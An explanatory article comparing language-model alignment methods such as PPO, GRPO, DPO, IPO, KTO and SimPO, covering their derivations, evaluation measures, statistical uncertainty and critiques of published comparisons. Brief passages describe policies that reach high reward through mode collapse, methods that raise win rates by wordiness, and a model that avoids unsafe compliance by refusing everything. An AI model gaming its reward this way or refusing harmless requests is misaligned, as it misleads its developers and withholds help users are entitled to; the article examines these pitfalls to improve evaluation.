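# Comparing alignment methods when none is best on every measure

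## Which methods are being compared, and what does "better" mean?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and writes by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities. Its developers first train it to predict text from a very large collection of documents, after which it continues documents well but answers questions badly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, gives two models the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had only the first stage of training, names George W. Bush and then rambles through executive orders, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, names him, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

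An alignment method is a training procedure that shifts a language model's outputs towards stated preferences or a reward. Researchers have published many such methods, and their comparisons disagree about which is best. In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) compared seventeen methods across more than 3,500 training runs and found a leading group of five. To interpret a result like this, readers need to know what the methods do, what the researchers measured, and how much the results could vary by chance.

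### From demonstrations to preferences

Most recipes begin with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with a good response to each and train the model to predict those responses token by token. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe many later teams copied, started from roughly 10,000 such examples. Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them written by other models. The resulting model answers questions in the expected format, but its training data contains only responses to imitate, with no comparisons between better and worse ones.

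Preference data supply that contrast. Each record contains a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure, in which the fine-tuned model writes two responses to one prompt and a human labeller picks the better one. People often find this easier than writing an expert answer. In many current datasets, another language model picks the better response.

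A triple records which response won and says nothing about by how much. To get from choices to scores, researchers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that response 1 beats response 2 depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of two gives 88%. A reward model is trained on preference data to produce such a score for any prompt and response. Since only differences matter, adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction. A reward of 3.2 therefore means nothing by itself and can't be compared with a 3.2 from a different reward model.

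### The shared objective

The model in training goes by the name of policy: the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses. The reference model is the fixed starting model, normally the one that supervised fine-tuning produced. Many alignment methods aim, directly or indirectly, at a policy that makes this quantity as large as possible:

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

Here x is a prompt, y is a response that the policy π writes to it, r is the reward and π₀ is the reference model. The first term is the expected reward, and the second is a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the reference model's. You can estimate it by sampling responses from the policy and averaging the difference between the log-probabilities that the two models give them. KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical,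 and it grows fast when the policy favours responses to which the reference model gives very low probability.

The number β sets how strongly the objective penalises drift from the reference model. In an invented example, a prompt has only two possible responses, which the reference model produces equally often, and the reward model scores one of them 1 and the other 0. With β = 2, the policy that maximises the objective produces the better response 62% of the time. With β = 1 it does so 73% of the time, and with β = 0.1 more than 99.9% of the time. So two training runs that differ only in β can produce very different policies.

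Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for penalizing a policy that moves away from the reference model. First, the reward model learned from responses like those of the reference model, so its scores become less trustworthy as the policy moves away. Second, the penalty preserves variety, whereas maximizing reward alone could make the policy collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. However, two of the methods below have no reference model, and Lambert reports that many developers who train on mathematics or code, where a program can check the answer, have switched the penalty off.

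### The methods

Reward-based methods optimise an explicit reward. In REINFORCE, the simplest of them, the policy generates a response and the reward model scores it. The update then makes that response more probable if its score is above a baseline and less probable if it is below. The baseline can be a running average or the average score of other responses to the same prompt.

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adds a value function and a clipping rule to this. The value function is a second network that predicts at each token how much reward is still to come, which lets the update credit individual tokens. The clipping rule stops the update for any token whose probability has already moved far enough in the desired direction since the policy generated it. PPO needs more memory because the value function is another model of roughly the policy's size.

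GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) keeps the clipping and drops the value function. The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, and each response's score is normalised by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 become roughly +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, so training makes the first response more likely and the last one less likely.

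All three are online because they train on responses the policy generates during training. Direct preference methods fit preference data without a separate reward model. In their usual form they are offline, meaning they learn from a fixed dataset.

DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains on triples and widens the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, each measured relative to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues derive it from the objective above. IPO (identity preference optimisation) uses the same triples but drops the Bradley–Terry assumption and softens the target, because DPO can overfit to noisy labels. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) needs only single responses with a thumbs up or a thumbs down, which are cheaper to collect than pairs.

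ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) trains a model to make the preferred response more likely, much as supervised fine-tuning does, and adds a small penalty based on the odds of the two responses. It needs no reference model. SimPO (simple preference optimisation) doesn't need one either, and it averages the log-probabilities of a response's tokens, whereas DPO adds them up.

Unlike the other methods, best-of-N does not train the model. The model writes N responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. Researchers include it as a baseline because it shows what the reward model can achieve through selection alone. It requires extra computation for every query instead of during training.

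| Method | Data it needs | Reward model or checker | Reference model | Usual form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | prompts | yes | usually | online |
| PPO | prompts | yes, plus a value function | usually | online |
| GRPO | prompts, several responses to each | yes | usually | online |
| DPO | triples | no | yes | offline |
| IPO | triples | no | yes | offline |
| KTO | single responses marked good or bad | no | yes | offline |
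| ORPO | triples | no | no | offline |
| SimPO | triples | no | no | offline |
| Best-of-N | prompts, N responses to each | yes | no | no training |

The results in the last column don't show how well the table's versions of DPO and "Best of N" perform, because Spangher and colleagues tested different versions. They ran DPO online, collecting new preferences during training, and their "Best of N" is a cloning method that trains the policy to imitate the winning response.

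### What a comparison can measure

Reward is the most convenient measure, because reward-based training produces it anyway. But the method is trained to increase reward, so a high score is weak evidence that it succeeded. Spangher and colleagues found that some policies reached high reward while suffering mode collapse, repeating identical outputs. One failed summary they print mostly repeats a single word fragment. KL divergence should be reported alongside reward, because it measures how far the policy drifted from the reference model to reach its score. A very large KL divergence can also be the first sign of a bug.

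Win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge, human or machine, prefers one system's response to another's. It comes closer to what users care about, but interpreting it requires knowing the opponent, the judge and the prompts. In the study by Spangher and colleagues, the opponent was the model after supervised fine-tuning, and the judge was a 7-billion-parameter model whose accuracy the researchers put at 70%. A 60% win rate would be harder to reach against a stronger opponent.

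Task accuracy is the share of correct answers on questions with a known answer, such as mathematics problems or programs that must pass tests. Summarisation only partly fits this definition. Researchers often score summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with that of one a person wrote, so a good summary that uses different words scores badly.

A model makes a safety error when it complies with a request it should refuse, or when it refuses a harmless one. A single "safety score" can hide which kind of error became less frequent, and a model can avoid the first kind entirely by refusing everything.

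Diversity is how much a model's responses to the same prompt differ. It matters a lot for fiction or brainstorming but hardly at all for arithmetic. Response length is hard to interpret. Lambert notes that average users tend to like longer answers, so a method can raise its win rate partly by making the model wordier. This problem became common enough that AlpacaEval, an automated chat test, now corrects for length.

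Compute can be measured as the amount used in the final training run or the amount used to find settings that work. Lambert estimates that the second can easily be 10 to 100 times as large. For the final runs, he cites figures from Olmo 3's developers, whose open model has 32 billion parameters. A full sweep of learning rates for DPO took them about 18 hours, on 64 processors per job, while their best reinforcement learning run later continued for another 21 days on 224 processors. The two stages had different purposes, so these figures are not a direct comparison of the methods, but they show why a small gain in accuracy may not be enough to decide between them.

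### How much of a gap is chance?

Every figure of this kind is an estimate from a limited sample. Its standard error measures how far estimates from samples of that size typically fall from the true value. For a win rate p from n comparisons, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n).

Spangher and colleagues used 200 prompts per method. On their summarisation task, with the larger judge, PPO won 58% of its comparisons and REINFORCE won 64%. The standard error for PPO is about 3.5 percentage points, so its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 65%, about two standard errors either way. The 6-point gap between the two methods has a standard error of nearly 5 points if we treat the two sets of comparisons as independent.

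By the usual convention, a difference is statistically significant if a gap at least that large would appear less than 5% of the time when the methods were equally good. Here it would appear about 22% of the time, so 200 prompts are too few to show whether PPO and REINFORCE differ in quality.

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size if it exists. Spangher and colleagues chose 200 prompts with the aim of 80% power, but a power figure is only meaningful for a particular size of difference. Here that size is the preference margin, δ, which is the distance of a true win rate from 50%. With 200 comparisons, a test at the 5% level has 80% power when δ is about 10 points, meaning one system truly wins 60% of the time. If it truly wins 55%, the same test misses the difference about 70% of the time. Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of comparisons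 needed, so reaching 80% power would then take around 780.

Using more prompts does not remove every source of chance. Models write by sampling, so the same model scores differently on repeated runs of the same test. In the Olmo 3 figures that Lambert reproduces, repeated runs had a standard deviation of 1.48 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 0.22 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A one-point lead is therefore unremarkable on GPQA but large on MMLU. Training adds more variation, because changing the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, produces a somewhat different model.

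### When no method wins everywhere

Suppose that the samples are large enough to ignore all this, and that three invented methods score as follows.

| Method | Win rate against the reference model | Accuracy on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 60% |
| B | 62% | 66% |
| C | 60% | 58% |

One method dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. A and B both dominate C, but neither dominates the other, because A has the higher win rate and B has the higher accuracy. The frontier is the set of methods that no other method in the comparison dominates, here A and B. Anyone who cares only about these two measures can discard C without deciding which measure matters more.

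That convenience can disappear when another measure is added. If C trains with half the compute of the other two and the comparison includes compute, neither of them dominates C any longer and it returns to the frontier. Ties aside, adding a measure can never push a method off the frontier but can easily bring one back, so a comparison that uses more measures is likely to rule out fewer methods.

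When no method is best on every measure, which one to choose depends on its intended use, so the table alone cannot settle whether A or B is better. A company building a chat assistant might pick A, and one building a mathematics tutor might pick B, and both would be reading the results correctly. Larger samples would make the four numbers more precise, but the choice would still depend on the use.

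## Why do methods with the same stated goal give different models?

PPO and DPO start from the same KL-penalised objective but usually produce different policies. They can differ because the derivation of DPO relies on assumptions that may not hold in real training.

### From the objective to the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues begin with the policy that would maximise the objective if a policy could be any distribution over responses at all:

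π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward. Z(x) is the sum of these products over every possible response, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. In the earlier example of two equally likely responses with rewards of 1 and 0, β = 1 gives products of 1.36 and 0.5. Z(x) is then 1.86, so the better response gets a probability of 1.36/1.86, or 73%.

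No other policy can do better than π*, because for any policy π the objective equals β log Z(x) − β · KL( π ‖ π* ). Only the second term depends on π, and it is zero exactly when π = π*.

Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, which has far too many possible responses. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

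The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the Z term cancels. Write y⁺ for the preferred response, y⁻ for the rejected one, and σ(z) for 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Let m be the gap between their log-ratios:

m = log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) )

For the optimal policy π*, the probability that y⁺ is preferred to y⁻ is σ(βm). DPO replaces π* with the policy being trained and maximizes the likelihood of the observed choices, so its loss for one pair is −log σ(βm).

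Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of σ(−βm). The weight starts at 0.5, when the policy equals the reference model, and falls to 0.12 when βm reaches 2. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

The quantity β log( π / π₀ ) acts as an implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any reward can be written in this form for some model π, up to a constant that depends on the prompt. But training a particular network on a finite dataset may not produce that model.

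### When both routes reach the same policy

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare DPO with two-stage training, which fits a reward model and then optimises a policy against it with PPO or a similar method. The two reach the same optimum, and the best one available, under these conditions:

- People's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.
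- The reward model can represent the true reward, and the policy can represent π*.
- Both methods have unlimited comparisons between responses sampled from the reference model.
- Both use the same β and reference model, and both optimisations run to completion.

Two-stage training and offline DPO can also agree when neither can represent the true reward. This happens if the reward model can express exactly the same rewards as the policy can express implicitly, because both methods then make the same mistake. Developers rarely match the two models this way. InstructGPT, for instance, paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy.

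### When a model cannot represent the truth

With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, Shi and colleagues' results depend on which of the two models is too limited.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent π* | Same result | DPO at least as good |
| Policy cannot represent π* | Two-stage training at least as good | Either can be better |

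A small example produces a strict gap in each direction. Two responses are equally good, with a reward of 12, and a third is bad, with a reward of 0. The good responses might be a brief answer and a thorough one, and the bad response a muddled answer of medium length. The reference model produces each response a third of the time, and β is 1. A model with limited capacity has to score the bad response exactly halfway between the two good ones.

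Suppose first that the policy has this limit. In the data, each good response nearly always beats the bad one. Raising one good response's score to fit its wins pushes the other good response below the bad one. These effects cancel, so the best fit gives all three responses the same score. DPO therefore leaves the policy at the reference model, and a third of its responses are bad. Two-stage training has the correct reward here and can search for the best policy within the limit, which favors one good response at the expense of the other. Under Shi and colleagues' cap on how strongly the policy can do this, it gives 87% to one good response, under 2% to the other and 12% to the bad one. Online DPO also stays at the reference model, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring it closer to the shared objective.

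Moving the limit from the policy to the reward model reverses the result. The reward model now gives all three responses the same score, so optimising against it leaves the policy unchanged. DPO with an unrestricted policy reaches π*, which produces the bad response about once in 300,000 attempts.

If both models have the limit, two-stage training and offline DPO give the same result, but online DPO can do better. With rewards of 24, 12 and 0, the first two methods produce the best response about 59% of the time and online DPO 87%. Fitting the comparison between the second-best and worst responses makes the best response less likely. This affects online DPO less because, as its policy shifts towards the best response, its freshly sampled data contain that comparison less often.

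A more capable reward model can even make two-stage training worse. In another of Shi and colleagues' examples, the reward model overstates the gap between good and bad responses, estimating it as 2 when it is 1, so the policy moves further from the reference model than the true reward justifies. DPO does better, but only by about five millionths of a point. These examples prove that such cases can exist, but they don't indicate how large a difference in performance to expect in practice.

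Shi and colleagues tested the direction of the main results on GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, using an existing harmlessness reward model as the ground truth. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. Two-stage training beat online DPO when only the policy was weak and lost to it when only the reward model was weak. It also lost when both were weak, which the researchers attribute to the reward model being the weaker of the two. Because they created each weakness deliberately, the tests support the mechanism but don't show how often it occurs in ordinary training.

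They also use the mechanism to explain why Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO outperformed PPO, noting that the reward model in that experiment started from GPT-2 Large and was trained for only three epochs. The explanation is plausible, but testing it would require rerunning the experiment with a stronger reward model.

### Why DPO may need more data

A reward model assigns a single score to a finished response. A policy must encode the same information in its next-token probabilities. The probability of each token has to reflect the rewards of everything the reference model might write after that token. A policy therefore has a harder function to learn than a reward model of the same size.

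Shi and colleagues quantify this using a task with two-token responses, in which the first token's reward depends on only k of its d features. They measure the squared error in predicted reward differences after n comparisons. A reward model restricted to k features has an error of order k log d / n. DPO's error is of order d / n, and no way of fitting the DPO model can improve on that order. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, k log d is about 345, compared with 1,000 for d, so the reward model's error would be roughly a third of DPO's if the unknown constants were equal.

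This result matters less in practice than it seems to, because finding the best k features generally means searching through subsets, which takes too much computation when there are many. For an estimator that needs less computation, the guarantee is only of order √(k log d / n). The lower limit on DPO's error holds once n reaches roughly d², which is a million comparisons in this example. With that many comparisons, the faster estimator's guarantee is about 0.019, looser than DPO's 0.001, so the proof shows a gap only between DPO and the subset-search estimator. The proof also doesn't extend directly to three or more tokens.

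The GPT-2 experiments separately support this. As the training data shrank from 9,000 comparisons to 1,000, an ordinary reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward.

### Missing comparisons and unfinished training

Even a perfectly flexible policy can go wrong on responses missing from the dataset. Suppose the reference model gives responses A, B and C a third of the time each, and the data compare only A with B. A policy that produces them 60%, 6.7% and 33.3% of the time has the same DPO loss as one that produces them 9%, 1% and 90% of the time, because A is nine times as likely as B in both. The loss would be the same even if C were nonsense. The two policies' KL divergences from the reference model are 0.25 and 0.74, so PPO-style training would penalise the second more heavily. It would also sample and score C, although a reward model that was not trained on anything like C may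 score it inaccurately.

Many developers reuse public datasets whose responses came from another model. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred responses. This brings the reference model closer to the data but doesn't add comparisons between the policy's own responses. Online DPO collects those comparisons, which is one reason to expect online and offline runs to differ.

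Methods with the same optimum can also give different models because they approach it differently and developers stop training before any method reaches it. Shi and colleagues show that online DPO, with suitably sampled pairs, approximately follows the shared objective, but the approximation can become poor when rewards are large or the implicit reward fits them badly. In their GPT-2 tests, they scaled the rewards by 0.4, 1 and 4, and two-stage training had a clear advantage at the largest scale.

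Offline DPO may have no finite optimum. Many datasets contain one label per pair, so the preferred response always wins within the data. The loss −log σ(βm) keeps falling as the margin m grows, whatever β is. If the policy is flexible enough to fit each pair separately, the resulting model depends on the learning rate and the number of steps.

### What a different loss changes

IPO gives each pair a finite target by replacing the logarithmic loss with a squared one:

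( m − 1 / (2β) )²

Once the log-ratio gap reaches 1/(2β), widening it further increases the IPO loss. When labellers disagree about a pair, the IPO loss is smallest at the average of the opposing targets. The table shows the value of βm at which each loss is smallest, for a single pair and a policy free to fit it.

| How often labellers prefer y⁺ | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.20 |
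| 90% | 2.20 | 0.40 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.49 |
| 100% | no limit | 0.50 |

Raising agreement from 99% to 100% increases the log-ratio gap enormously under DPO but barely changes it under IPO. At 90% agreement, β = 0.1 gives a gap of 22 under DPO and 4 under IPO, so running both at the same β is not a like-for-like comparison.

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that IPO's optimum has an explicit formula, while DPO's is generally the solution to an equation that involves both the reference model and the distribution from which the responses were sampled. The sampling matters most when preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, no set of scores can reproduce all three results. DPO then ranks the responses equally if the data contain every pair equally often, but puts A above B if most of the comparisons are between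 those two.

SimPO departs further from the shared objective. With |y| for the number of tokens in a response, its loss is:

−log σ( (β / |y⁺|) · log π(y⁺ | x) − (β / |y⁻|) · log π(y⁻ | x) − γ )

γ is the margin by which the preferred response should outscore the rejected one. Dividing by length changes which responses' scores are easiest to raise. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.05, DPO's log-ratio rises by 5 for a 100-token response and by 20 for a 400-token one. SimPO's average rises by 0.05 for both, so a long preferred response gains no advantage from its length.

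SimPO also drops π₀, so its loss has no term that measures drift from π₀. Only indirect limits on drift remain, such as a low learning rate or a short run. DPO's derivation from the KL-penalised objective does not apply to SimPO, so the two methods differ in their goals as well as their procedures.

### Is GRPO a form of DPO?

GRPO looks like a relative of PPO, but Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, argue that it works in much the same way as DPO. Their argument concerns tasks where a checker gives a correct response 1 and an incorrect one 0. If a share p of the group is correct, GRPO's normalised scores lead to an update proportional to:

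√( p(1 − p) ) · ( average gradient of correct responses − average gradient of incorrect responses )

GRPO and DPO both subtract the gradient of a worse response from that of a better one. GRPO multiplies this difference by a factor that is 0.43 when 4 of 16 responses are correct and 0.5 when half are. The factor is zero when all or none are correct, so such a group contributes nothing. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves, ignoring clipping, that the two gradients are built from the same pairwise differences with different positive weights.

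On this view, a large group mainly supplies more contrasts, so two responses should be enough. Wu and colleagues tested this by training three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics. Groups of two retained 98.1% of the average performance of groups of sixteen, using 12.5% of the sampled responses and 21% of the training time. However, the smaller group had lower mean accuracy in 19 of the 25 comparisons, by as much as 4.85 percentage points.

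These experiments compare versions of GRPO with each other, so they cannot show that GRPO and DPO would produce similar models. DPO's weight on a pair shrinks as the policy learns that pair, while GRPO's weight on a prompt depends on how often the policy solves it. GRPO also keeps sampling new responses. Wu and colleagues leave for future work the case where scores fall between 0 and 1, as a reward model's would.

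They also leave out the KL penalty, on the grounds that it doesn't alter the core behaviour. That omission matters a lot when choosing between models, because changing β alone can produce a very different policy, as the two-response example showed.

### Which conditions can a practitioner check?

In theory, which of these methods is better depends on conditions, some of which developers can measure. Shi and colleagues attribute the gap between two-stage training and DPO to the quality of two rewards, the reward model's and the one implicit in the DPO policy. Both can score any response, so a developer can test how well each predicts labellers' choices on pairs held out from training. Those pairs should include responses from the trained policies, since a reward that is accurate on the reference model's responses may be less accurate on theirs.

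A reward model can rank responses correctly and still misjudge the gap between them, as the one that doubled a true gap did. Among pairs where a model predicts a 73% preference, labellers should choose the favoured response about 73% of the time. Checking this requires several labels for some pairs, which would also reveal cycles that no Bradley–Terry score can fit. To test whether the reward model is too small, a developer can train a larger one on the same data and see whether its held-out predictions improve.

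To check coverage, a developer can track the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses during DPO. If both fall, probability may be moving to responses outside the dataset, which are worth sampling and reading. Training for longer shows whether the KL divergence and held-out predictions have settled. It is much harder to establish whether a network could represent π*, because calculating π* requires the true reward, which nobody has. A developer who suspects the policy is the limiting factor can train more of its layers, or a larger model, and see whether the gap between the methods narrows.

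## Does the ranking change with what is measured?

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, EACL student workshop, 2026) compared PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO on factuality, safety, conciseness, proactivity and diversity. No method was best on all five. The paper reports that DPO and KTO were the most factual on unfamiliar prompts, DPO and PPO were the safest, and PPO best balanced conciseness with proactivity. Its appendices support some of these claims better than others.

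### Models, data and scores

Most of the results come from LLaMA-7B, a Meta model from 2023. The researchers started from a version with supervised fine-tuning on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. They then trained it with each method on AlpacaFarm preferences mixed with about 10,800 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, in which one response is safe and the other is not. The two baselines were the fine-tuned model and best-of-16, which used PPO's reward model to choose among 16 of the fine-tuned model's responses. The fine-tuned model wasn't trained on the safety data, so its poor safety scores are weak evidence against supervised fine-tuning as a method. The researchers repeated the comparison on Qwen2, a newer model family from Alibaba, but without PPO.

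Some test prompts were in-distribution, meaning they came from the same sources as the training data. The rest were out-of-distribution. The harmless ones were 805 prompts from AlpacaEval, 533 "sequential instructions" that pack several steps into one request, and 1,311 Reddit posts to summarise. The harmful ones were 700 requests from BeaverTails and 1,000 from DataAdvisor.

For most qualities, Llama 3.1 70B compared each response with a reference answer, one criterion at a time. The score is the share of responses it judged at least as good as the reference. Ties count as successes, so a 60% score is easier to reach than a 60% win rate.

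| Quality | Prompts | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | harmless | an answer as accurate and complete as the reference; for summaries, no unsupported claims according to a separate classifier |
| Conciseness | harmless | an answer as brief and relevant as the reference |
| Safety | both | an average of general harmlessness, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones |
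| Proactivity | harmful | explaining the danger or offering a safe alternative, adjusted for the rate of correct refusals |
| Diversity | harmless | differences among 16 responses to the same prompt |

The next table gives the LLaMA-7B results, as percentages, on unfamiliar prompts. In each cell, the first number is for AlpacaEval or BeaverTails and the second is for the sequential instructions or DataAdvisor.

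| Method | Factuality | Safety | Conciseness | Proactivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.5 / 75.8 | 60.2 / 38.8 | 48.7 / 58.0 | 9.9 / 0.5 |
| Best-of-16 | 62.6 / 82.9 | 68.9 / 50.6 | 33.5 / 37.3 | 20.2 / 4.2 |
| PPO | 58.9 / 75.4 | 86.2 / 98.4 | 56.1 / 55.0 | 46.1 / 32.8 |
| DPO | 66.2 / 85.0 | 91.7 / 98.0 | 25.6 / 29.6 | 63.2 / 74.7 |
| KTO | 66.9 / 85.8 | 80.3 / 77.3 | 31.9 / 37.9 | 36.8 / 23.5 |
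| ORPO | 62.1 / 81.1 | 71.2 / 69.4 | 44.1 / 52.9 | 22.7 / 19.2 |

### Factuality

KTO and DPO have the two highest factuality scores on both sets of prompts. Their lead over PPO is 7 to 10 points, at least three standard errors if we treat the methods' results as independent. Their lead over the other methods is less certain. DPO is ahead of best-of-16 by 3.6 points on AlpacaEval and 2.1 on the sequential instructions, with standard errors of 2.4 and 2.2.

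Janiak and colleagues also calculated 95% confidence intervals by resampling the prompts 1,000 times. They give examples of the intervals' widths but don't report the interval for any particular method. For factuality, the widths range from about 0.8 to 6.8 points, which they consider narrow. But an interval 6.8 points wide extends 3.4 points either side of the estimate, far more than the 0.7-point gap between KTO and DPO on AlpacaEval.

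The researchers also write that supervised fine-tuning generalised worst on factuality. But in the table, PPO scores slightly lower than supervised fine-tuning on both sets, although the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

On the Reddit summaries, where factuality means the absence of unsupported claims, best-of-16 leads with 88.3%, compared with 81.2% for DPO and 80.5% for KTO. So which method looks most factual depends partly on how the researchers defined factuality. Length may also affect the scores, since the judge's definition includes completeness. The three most factual systems on AlpacaEval and on the sequential instructions are also the three least concise, and the study doesn't test accuracy separately from thoroughness.

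### Safety

On the two unfamiliar prompt sets, DPO and PPO are clearly the safest methods on LLaMA-7B, and KTO scores 6 to 21 points lower. PPO is 0.4 points ahead of DPO on DataAdvisor, so the paper's claim that DPO came first on both sets is not quite right. The appendix tables conflict on familiar prompts. One gives safety scores of 98.0% for KTO and 96.6% for DPO, but the scores calculated by averaging the component error rates in the others are 96.8% for KTO and 98.5% for DPO.

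With Qwen2, the order of DPO and KTO reverses. The KTO model complied with about 16% of the harmful requests in the unfamiliar sets, and the DPO model with 42%. Janiak and colleagues describe the trade-offs as consistent across the two models, but this one differs between them.

### Conciseness and proactivity

PPO is the most concise method on AlpacaEval and DPO the least, while DPO is the most proactive on both sets of harmful requests. Whether PPO has the best balance depends on how balance is defined, and the researchers give no formula. If it is the simple average of the two scores, PPO beats DPO on the first set of unfamiliar prompts, 51% to 44%, but trails it on the second, 44% to 52%, and on familiar prompts. If methods are instead ranked by the lower of their two scores, PPO comes first on all three sets, though it leads ORPO by only 0.2 points on the familiar prompts. The claim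 that PPO has the best balance therefore suits a developer who wants to avoid a serious weakness in either quality. The judge agreed with human annotators least often on conciseness, at 63% of the time.

Janiak and colleagues use response length to explain the link between the two qualities. DPO tends to produce long responses, which leaves room to explain a refusal and suggest something safer, but also puts unnecessary material in ordinary answers. This is plausible for DPO but doesn't explain the other methods well. KTO is nearly as wordy as DPO on AlpacaEval, yet it is less proactive than PPO, the most concise of the six methods.

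The proactivity ranking is closer to the safety ranking than to the length ranking. On BeaverTails, the six systems rank in the same order on proactivity and safety, and on DataAdvisor only DPO and PPO swap places. One likely reason is that the judge lowers a response's proactivity score if it gives harmful instructions. The adjustment for correct refusals should reduce this overlap, but the similar rankings suggest that much of it remains. Limiting DPO's responses to PPO's typical length and scoring them again would show how much of DPO's proactivity score depends on length.

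### Three measures of diversity

Janiak and colleagues measured diversity in three ways. Sentence-BERT, a model that turns each response into a vector, measures how far apart the responses are in meaning. EAD (expectation-adjusted distinct) counts different word sequences and corrects for length. NLI (natural language inference) uses a classifier to check whether one response implies another. On AlpacaEval the three gave these results, with higher numbers meaning more diversity:

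| Method | Sentence-BERT | EAD | NLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.288 | 0.764 | 0.750 |
| PPO | 0.302 | 0.769 | 0.776 |
| DPO | 0.261 | 0.782 | 0.757 |
| KTO | 0.195 | 0.805 | 0.769 |
| ORPO | 0.308 | 0.811 | 0.771 |

KTO comes last for variety of meaning but second for variety of wording. Its responses evidently make similar points in different words. Variety of meaning would matter to someone who wants sixteen ideas for a story, but someone who wants sixteen phrasings of one slogan might care more about variety of wording.

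By Sentence-BERT score, DPO and KTO produced less diverse responses than supervised fine-tuning on all four sets of harmless prompts, but PPO produced more diverse responses on AlpacaEval and on the familiar prompts. The researchers' conclusion that every method except ORPO reduced diversity therefore does not hold for PPO on those prompts.

Averaging the measures hides these disagreements, and the published averages also contain errors. The paper describes its overall diversity score as the mean of all three measures, but the published figures match the mean of Sentence-BERT and EAD alone. For the Reddit summaries, the high-temperature figures equal one minus that mean, so ORPO appears to be the least diverse method (0.377) when its component scores make it the most diverse (0.624).

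### The effect of temperature

All the results in the tables above use a temperature of 1.0. Temperature is a setting that users or developers choose after training, when they run the model. At 1.0 the model draws from its own next-token probabilities. Janiak and colleagues also tested 0.1, where the model almost always picks the most likely token.

On familiar prompts, the methods' overall diversity scores ranged from 0.135 to 0.162 at a temperature of 0.1 and from 0.459 to 0.485 at a temperature of 1.0. Temperature affected the score more than ten times as much as the choice of method did. It also changed the ranking, with KTO going from the most diverse method at 0.1 to the least diverse at 1.0.

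The ranking on AlpacaEval factuality also changes with temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, ORPO (64.2%) and best-of-16 (64.0%) were slightly ahead of DPO (63.4%), but at 1.0 DPO was about 4 points ahead of both. Best-of-16 is especially sensitive to temperature. Between 0.1 and 1.0, its safety score on DataAdvisor rose from 41.0% to 50.6%, and its conciseness on AlpacaEval fell from 46.3% to 33.5%. At 0.1 the 16 candidates are nearly identical, so selecting one with the reward model has little effect. At 1.0 the selection has more effect, which improves some scores and worsens others.

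PPO's results at temperature 0.1 are uncertain because the appendix tables are inconsistent. One gives its conciseness on AlpacaEval as 58.4%, but the error rate in another implies 17.1%, which would make PPO the least concise of all the systems. The 58.4% figure is more believable because it is close to PPO's 56.1% at temperature 1.0. Still, the claim about balance is safer at 1.0, where the tables are consistent.

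### Does preference training trade diversity for generalisation?

Janiak and colleagues built their study on *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023). Its widely cited conclusion was that PPO generalised better than supervised fine-tuning but produced less diverse responses. The 2023 study used LLaMA-7B for summarising and following instructions, and used GPT-4 to judge each response against a reference.

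PPO had a higher win rate than supervised fine-tuning on every test set, familiar or not. But a method can do well on unfamiliar prompts simply because it does well everywhere, so Kirk and colleagues also measured the generalisation gap, which is the score on familiar prompts minus the score on unfamiliar ones. The two methods had similar gaps when models trained on Reddit posts summarised news articles and when instruction models were tested on AlpacaEval. PPO's gap was clearly smaller only on the sequential instructions, the hardest test.

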